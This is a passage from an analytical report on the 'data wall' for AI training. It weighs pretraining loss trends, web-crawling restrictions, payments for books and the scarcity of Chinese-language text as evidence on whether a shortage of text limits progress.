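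Pretraining loss is a more direct measure because later training does not affect it. According to Pachocki, step-by-step reasoning does not lower it either. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and nearly two years later GPT-4.5 reached only 0.876. Sutskever and Musk spoke during this period of little improvement, and what they said was a reasonable description of the previous eighteen months. OpenAI's loss then fell below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, which would take about five months to reach from 0.76 at the 2026 rate of decline.

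The world's stock of human text hardly grew between 2024 and 2026, yet OpenAI's curve did not stay flat. This suggests that either a shortage of text had not flattened the curve, or OpenAI found a substitute. In either case, the data wall did not stop progress. Kaplan has since published a curve for Anthropic that also falls over time, so the improvement is not unique to OpenAI.

The curve is still an imperfect test of a text shortage. OpenAI measures the loss on its own code, and code is the easiest kind of text for a developer to generate and check automatically. A company could also lower this loss by training on a larger share of code, and Raschka sees the choice of that share as a likely source of future gains. No company has published a comparable curve for history, law or medicine, where checked synthetic data help least and a shortage would probably appear first.

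Raschka also wants to see the losses plotted against training computation instead of release date. Without that plot, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI trained a much larger model or found a better method. Stanford HAI reports that training computation, which outsiders can estimate, has continued to rise, so size probably explains part of the fall in losses.

Companies' statements and actions suggest that they consider pretraining worth paying for. Pachocki thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027. Microsoft AI (2026) built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch instead of training it to imitate an existing one, and describes its pretraining as a simple scaling approach with repeated improvements to the architecture and the data. Companies have an interest in sounding confident, so these statements are weaker evidence than the loss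 curves. Their effort on data is more convincing. In the experiments by Patel and Han, the larger share of past efficiency gains came from collecting web pages more widely and extracting and filtering their text better.

### Paid, blocked and scarce text

The forecast's estimate of the stock of text does not account for growing restrictions on access. Many websites use a robots.txt file to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used public collection of web text. Within a year, robots.txt restrictions had closed off about 5 per cent of C4's tokens, and over 28 per cent of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. The sites' terms of service restricted 45 per cent of C4's tokens.

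The formula for shifts in the forecast date implies that losing 5 per cent of the stock would bring exhaustion forward by about three weeks, and losing 45 per cent by about eight months. The loss is more serious among the best sources, because the most actively maintained sites are also the most likely to forbid crawling. But robots.txt is only a request, and developers keep the copies they made before a site changed its policy.

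Payments for text have also grown, but higher payments don't necessarily mean that text is scarce. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly 480,000 pirated books, or about $3,000 each. A book of 100,000 words is about 125,000 tokens, so at that rate a trillion tokens of books would cost about $25 billion. But the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. A developer who bought 8 million books at $20 each would pay $160 million for the same trillion tokens, plus scanning costs. The settlement mostly reflects the legal penalty for copying, so it is weak evidence of how much useful text remains.

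Chinese text is the clearest case of scarcity. Stan reports that Chinese makes up 1.3 per cent of web content, against nearly half for English, 6 per cent for Spanish and 5 per cent for Japanese. If the same share held for tokens, the indexed web would contain about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese. Epoch AI assumes that 10 to 40 per cent of web text is usable, which would leave developers with 0.7 trillion to 2.7 trillion, less than a tenth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed. WeChat and Douyin, two of China's largest platforms, do not share their data with outside developers, and publishers have begun to forbid AI training on their work.

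Chinese companies nevertheless trained most of the recent models in the first table, and Stanford HAI counts 30 notable Chinese models in 2025, against 50 American ones. They manage this by also training on other languages. Alibaba's 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3 cover 119 languages and dialects. A shortage of text in one language therefore need not limit a model's general ability, though it could leave gaps in its knowledge of subjects discussed mainly in that language. Much of the missing Chinese text also already exists on platforms whose owners do not share it. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, health care, finance and agriculture.
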